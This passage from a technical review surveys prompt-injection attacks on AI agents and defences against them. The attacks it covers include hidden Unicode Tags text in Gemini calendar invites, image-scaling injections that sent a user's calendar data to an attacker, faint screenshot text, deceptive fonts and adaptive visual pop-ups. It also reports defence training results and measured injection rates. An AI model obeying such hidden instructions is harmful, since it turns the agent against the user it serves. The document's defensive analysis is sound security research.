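Training accounts for most of the improvement against GCG, but the labels matter a great deal against NeuExe. When the researchers switched off the attention bias B in the finished model but kept the label vectors, fixed attacks succeeded 68 to 90% of the time across four test collections, compared with 17 to 33% for the original model without any defence. The label vectors therefore gave no protection by themselves. The finished model depended on receiving very little of a planted instruction, and had not learned to read one and decline to follow it.

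That creates a problem for ordinary use, because an agent can't summarise an untrusted web page if it can barely draw on the page's text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the defence suppresses legitimate untrusted content along with attacks. In their training examples and the held-out examples from the same collection, they labelled only the planted instruction as untrusted and the document around it as trusted. An application could label text this precisely only if it already knew where the injection was. On general instructions, judges preferred the defended Llama model's answers to the original's 48.8% of the time, close to an even split, but this doesn't test whether the defended model can work with an untrusted document.

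The attention bias thus resembles an encoder that merges inputs. If it removed all influence of untrusted text on the reply, it would prevent this class of attack, but the model could no longer use anything helpful in that text. If some influence remains, a better attack might exploit it. A strongly negative bias gives GCG a very weak gradient, much as thermometer coding did for attacks on images. An attacker could try computing the gradient with a smaller bias and testing each candidate on the real model. Zhang and colleagues took both of their attacks from earlier work. They don't report an attack of this kind, or one that targets attention like that of Pandya and colleagues.

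### The same mark with harder training

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) marks untrusted data with a separate message role, as Meta-SecAlign does, but changes how the model learns to respect that mark. The paper identifies two weaknesses in Meta-SecAlign's training. It used only simple fixed attacks, and it penalised the model for differing too much from the original, undefended model, even on inputs where that model was easy to mislead.

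For each training example, let x be a harmless input and x′ the same input with a planted instruction. Let y⁺ be a reply to the user's instruction and y⁻ a reply to the planted one. SecPO minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x′) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x′) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how strongly the comparison with π₀ counts. The only change from DPO is that π₀ receives the harmless x instead of the attacked x′. The reference is therefore what the original model would have done without the injection, which is exactly how a secure and useful model should behave.

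This concentrates training on the injections that work. DPO starts by giving every example a weight of 0.5. SecPO starts with σ(βΔ), where Δ measures how far the injection pushed the original model from y⁺ towards y⁻. An injection that had no effect still gets a weight of 0.5, but one with βΔ = 3 gets 0.95.

Chen and colleagues also trained on much stronger attacks. They had PAIR rewrite each attack repeatedly and selected the best of up to 240 attempts. On AgentDojo, they ran the search attack from Nasr and colleagues with 800 attempts per task. It succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against their model, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Across three adaptive attacks, the highest success rate was 13.3% against their model and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. Their model's performance on nine benchmarks of ordinary ability did not noticeably fall.

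Stronger training attacks reduced attack success by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the test attack, and the new loss reduced it by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6 compared with DPO. Neither change added a new kind of mark. As with the image tokenizers that Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained, adversarial training greatly narrowed the class of attacks that worked without changing the form of the representation.

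Prompt injection still works, and the 8.8% success rate may underestimate what determined human attackers can achieve. On a subset of the scenarios in the 2025 evaluation by Nasr and colleagues, human participants collectively succeeded every time, while the search attack succeeded 69% of the time. Chen and colleagues leave white-box attackers out of their main threat model, arguing that gradient attacks produce unreadable text that a filter can catch. They report better resistance to GCG, one such attack, but they have released the model's weights, so attackers can use them to search for more readable attacks.

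Their definition of prompt injection also assumes that the application knows which inputs to trust and that the agent should never follow instructions in untrusted data. It doesn't cover a user's request that an agent follow the steps in a downloaded guide. A model trained to ignore every instruction in the data would fail at that task. To do it safely, a model would need some other way to recognise a harmful step.

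### Screenshots mix their sources

Marks are harder to apply when an agent works from pictures of a screen. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* tests computer-use agents, which see the page only as a screenshot and click by coordinates. The user's request arrives separately, so an application can label the whole screenshot as data. But the agent has to act on what the screenshot shows, including buttons, forms and sign-in notices.

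A web page's code stores a site's own button and an advertiser's pop-up as separate elements, each with its own destination. Rendering the page turns both into pixels, and the image encoder isn't given which element each pixel came from. A single image patch can contain parts of both. Labelling the screenshot as data therefore distinguishes the page from the user, but it doesn't distinguish between parts of the page.

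The benchmark exploits this with pop-ups that look like ordinary notices, such as a message that the user's session has expired. The harmful destination is in the page's code but doesn't appear in the screenshot. The benchmark combines ten websites, six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes (downloading a file, entering login details and granting a permission) to make 180 pages for each of two kinds of agent. An attack succeeds only if the agent completes the harmful action before the defence raises an alarm.

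The adaptive attacker can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds. After each round, a language model uses the feedback to revise the pop-up's wording and the page's appearance, without adding pixel noise. Against ten defence configurations for computer-use agents, these attacks succeeded 91.87% of the time on average. The defences included detectors that inspect the screenshot, checks on each proposed action, and warnings in the agent's prompt.

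The second kind of agent also receives a list of the page's interactive elements, with each element's number, type and label but not its source or destination. Attacks on this kind of agent succeeded 91.99% of the time across eleven configurations. Adding text to the picture evidently gives little protection if the text omits the information that would expose the attack.

These attacks resemble phishing more than a planted command, since a person might also click "Continue" on a convincing notice. A model that refused every instruction in a screenshot could not use most websites. Chen and colleagues report that their model resists adaptive visual injections even though they did not set out to defend against them, so some of what it learned from text may carry over to images. But resistance to planted instructions may not extend to a harmless-looking notice that hides where it leads.

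A browser could in principle label each region of a screenshot with the part of the page that drew it and the site that supplied it. These labels would help an agent distinguish an advertiser's pop-up from the site's own sign-in form. But if an attacker inserted the pop-up into the site's own code, the browser would give it the same label as the genuine form.

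## Deployed systems whose parts read the same input differently

A screenshot agent and its user see the same pop-up, but in many products the user, the safety filter and the model each receive a different form of the input. An attacker can then write something that one of them reads and another doesn't. This weakness comes from the difference between two representations, so testing either one alone won't find it.

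### One calendar entry, three readings

*ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by the security researcher vict0ni, describes a calendar invitation whose title appeared on screen as "Meeting". When Google's Gemini assistant read the event to the invited user, it gave the title as "Meeting. It is optional." The extra sentence was written in Unicode characters that the calendar doesn't display. The table compares the calendar and Gemini with a hypothetical filter.

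| Reader | What it gets from the title |
|---|---|
| The invited person | Meeting |
| A filter that searches for the word "optional" | no match, because the hidden letters have different character codes |
| Gemini | Meeting. It is optional. |

Let h(x) be what a person sees when a device displays x, and φ(x) what the model receives. To hide text from the person, an attacker needs an x′ with h(x′) = h(x) but φ(x′) ≠ φ(x). An encoder prevents these attacks if it gives the same output for all inputs that look the same on the display. Byte encoding doesn't do this, because a byte-level model receives all four bytes of each hidden character. Rendering the text as an image does, if the service draws it exactly as the user's screen does.

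The opposite attack changes h(x) but leaves φ(x) almost unchanged, so the person reads something that the model can't. To rule out both attacks, the encoder would have to merge exactly the inputs that the display merges, but displays vary with the device, browser and font.

### Characters that only the model receives

The hidden characters belong to Unicode's Tags block, which duplicates ordinary letters, digits and punctuation as characters that most software doesn't display. According to Cyber Security News, Gemini passed them to the model without normalising them. In one test, the visible prompt was for five random words, but Gemini followed a hidden instruction to print "FireTail". vict0ni could also change the organiser and meeting link that Gemini reported for a calendar invitation, even if the user had never accepted it.

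The researcher, identified by Android Authority as Markopoulos, works with the security company FireTail. His tests found that Gemini, DeepSeek and xAI's Grok were vulnerable, while ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot were not. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* attributes the difference to some form of input cleaning. If that is right, a step before the tokenizer protected the second group, and the other developers could add a similar step without retraining their models.

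Markopoulos reported the problem to Google on 18 September 2025. Google planned no fix and replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering", as quoted in BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. That description fits a false organiser, which does harm only if the user believes it, although even a suspicious user who checked the calendar would find nothing wrong there. The description is much less accurate for an assistant that can search an inbox or send messages. Amazon's security engineers disagreed with Google and advised treating protections against such attacks as a basic part of any critical application.

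In January 2026, FireTail's *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* reported a second version, based on work by Paul Butler, that hides text inside an emoji. Gemini and Grok read the hidden text, but ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's assistant did not. DeepSeek had failed the earlier test, so either its developer had added a filter in the meantime or the model couldn't decode the new form. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* encodes any sequence of bytes with only two invisible characters. Deleting the Tags block therefore still leaves attackers other ways to hide text.

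Attackers can also hide ordinary letters. Schneier, in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, describes a 2025 demonstration by the researcher Bargury, who put instructions for ChatGPT into a shared document in white, size-one type. The model reads plain English where a person sees only a blank space. In July 2025, Tom's Hardware reported a similar attack on Gemini's email summaries, found by the security group 0din. Google had already published countermeasures after reports in 2024, but 0din said the technique still worked. Unicode cleaning does not stop these attacks, because the characters are normal and only their size and colour hide them.

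### Pictures that change when they shrink

Many products shrink large pictures before encoding them, and a picture that looks harmless at full size can contain readable words once shrunk. Reducing the width and height to a quarter turns every block of 16 pixels into one. The simplest method copies a single pixel from each block. If that pixel is white and the rest are black, the block's average brightness is about 6%, so it looks nearly black to a person, but the small picture gets a white pixel. Other methods blend neighbouring pixels with unequal weights, which weakens the effect.

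In August 2025, Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* demonstrated this on Gemini's web interface, API and command-line tool, on Google's Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant, and on the AI product Genspark. In the command-line tool, the hidden words made the agent send data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker. This required a configuration that approved the agent's actions automatically. The tool showed no preview of the picture, while Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture instead of the shrunken one the model received. The attack first required working out how each product shrank pictures, because software libraries do it differently. The article reports no response from Google or Genspark, and no fix.

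Many large pictures shrink to the same small one, just as pixel rounding turns many pictures into one. But here this helps the attacker, who starts from the small picture with the words in it and chooses a harmless-looking large picture that shrinks to it.

SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* notes that researchers had already used the underlying trick against older vision systems that required a fixed image size. The abstract of the Trail of Bits team's later Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), lists audio conversion and other preprocessing steps as further places where an injection can appear.

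### Faint text and false fonts

Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that answers questions about screenshots. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions in a web image as faint blue letters on yellow. When a user took a screenshot of the page, the assistant read the letters and treated them as commands. Chaikin and Sahib, who work for the competing browser maker Brave, reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October. Their timeline lists neither a reply nor a fix.

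They also found that another AI browser, Fellou, obeyed instructions in plainly visible text as soon as a user asked it to open a page. They had reported this in August, again with no answer listed. Fellou failed to separate the page from the user's request. There was no difference in how the text was read, so making Fellou's inputs consistent would not have helped.

The browser-security company LayerX tested the opposite mismatch in December 2025. A web page can supply its own font file, which determines the shape displayed for each character. LayerX built a page whose code contained harmless video-game fan fiction and a block of apparent gibberish. The page's styling hid the fan fiction, and its font displayed the gibberish as readable instructions that would have given an attacker control of the visitor's computer if the visitor followed them. Eleven assistants that read a page's code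 without drawing it, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, told the user that the page was safe.

LayerX reported this to seven companies. Microsoft accepted the report and, according to LayerX, was the only one to address the problem fully. Google gave the report high priority, then closed it in January 2026 because the attack relied too heavily on social engineering. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the makers of the Dia browser said it was outside the scope of their reporting programmes. Perplexity called the problem a known limitation of language models that process web content.

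Those answers have some basis, since the user still has to carry out the instructions. But the user had asked the assistant because the instructions looked suspicious, and the assistant answered confidently without seeing the rendered page.

The two cases suggest that changing the representation can move a vulnerability. An assistant that reads the page's code misses text created by a font but receives text that the page's styling hides from the user. One that reads a screenshot sees what the font draws but may also read letters too faint for the user to see. This is an inference from separate products, because nobody has tested one assistant in both forms against both attacks.

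### Filters as a third reader

A filter reads the input separately from the model it protects, which gives attackers another reading to exploit. In *TokenBreak*'s tests, text classifiers with BPE or WordPiece tokenizers missed altered text that those with Unigram tokenizers caught. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* describes an August 2026 case in which harmful text became readable only after the system had accepted the input.

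All these reports come from people who looked for failures and published the ones they found. The reports prove that mismatched readings exist in widely used products, which laboratory tests on open models can't do, but they rarely include the number of failed attempts, so they don't show how often an attack would work. Causes are also hard to establish from outside. For example, Chaikin and Sahib could not tell whether Comet extracted the faint text with a separate text-recognition program or with the model itself, because its code isn't public. The affected products also differ in their cleaning steps, models and tools, so their encoders can't be ranked by which products failed.

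### Injection rates by interface

Developers testing their own systems can count attack attempts and turn safeguards off. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, reports injection tests for several interfaces. The coding and screen-control tests used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, with 200 attempts per scenario. The browser test used attacks prepared against an older Claude model, with 10 attempts per scenario. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success.

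| Interface | No added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Screen control | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

A second test in the same system card suggests that screenshots are not, in general, a safer form of input than text. It replayed attacks from public competitions, and with 15 attempts an attacker succeeded 4.1% of the time in screen control, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use.

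The coding rows also provide little evidence about Fable 5.1, because Anthropic's safety classifiers pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the answered requests in the first coding test but only 10% in screen control, so the table largely compares Opus 4.8 reading code with Fable 5.1 reading screens. No attack succeeded on the 369 coding requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, or on the 2,826 it answered in the test with the stronger attacker.

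The choice of attacker mattered even more. On the same 40 coding scenarios, the earlier version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning, and the stronger version succeeded in 90.93%. Anthropic considers the stronger test unrealistically favorable to the attacker, which trains on the same scenarios it is tested on.

Older figures reverse the order of the interfaces again. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 coding attempts. In screen control, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

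The benchmarks also change. In July, The Decoder gave Opus 5's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark as 2.0% after 15 attempts. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model, on a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. It also corrects an error in earlier cards, where Gray Swan had labelled some runs "without thinking" although the models were reasoning before they answered.

Comparing successive models on one interface is more informative. In Anthropic's July 2026 card, browser attacks without safeguards succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5, both with extended reasoning. The kind of input stayed the same while the rate fell by almost nine-tenths, so the interface alone doesn't determine the rate. The figures don't show how much of the drop came from training and how much from any change to the encoder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the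 newer Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test.

### Giving every part the same input

The direct remedy for mismatched readings is to convert the input x once and give the result, N(x), to the screen, the filter and the model. The conversion has to happen before filtering. Otherwise, an attacker can write "Ｍｅｅｔｉｎｇ" in full-width letters, which a filter looking for "Meeting" won't match, and the conversion may then turn it into the plain word for the model. With pictures, the filter has to examine the shrunken version that the model receives.

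Removing invisible characters from text can lose information. Unicode uses Tags characters to specify the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, so deleting all Tags characters turns each of these flags into a plain black one. A programmer looking for a stray invisible character in a file also needs the assistant to receive it. A service could instead make hidden characters visible to everyone, which keeps the information but clutters ordinary messages, since many common emoji contain invisible characters.

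Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of image uploads rather than shrinking the images. If a product must transform an image, they recommend showing the user the version the model receives, even in command-line tools. A size limit would inconvenience anyone with a modern phone camera. A preview works only if someone looks at it, so it wouldn't help when an agent opens a hundred images on its own.

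For web pages, LayerX proposes rendering each page, extracting the visible text and comparing it with the text in the code. This would require processing every page twice. It would also raise false alarms, because legitimate pages contain plenty of text that isn't on screen, such as closed menus and descriptions for blind visitors. Tolerating such differences would leave attackers some room to exploit them. LayerX's least demanding suggestion is that an assistant should not call a page safe if it can't render it.

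A filter and a model may represent the same text differently because they tokenize it differently. A developer could build the filter on the model's own tokenizer, but the two might then share vulnerabilities, as Llama 3 and LlamaGuard did with adversarial token splits.

Checks on an agent's actions depend less on how the agent read the input. Trail of Bits recommends that text in a picture never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic's browser safeguards combine a detector for injected instructions with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, though the fall from 2.64% to 0% doesn't show how much each contributed. A confirmation request has to show the action itself, such as the address a message will go to. If it shows the assistant's description instead, hidden text like that in the calendar invitation could cause the request to show the user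 a false name.
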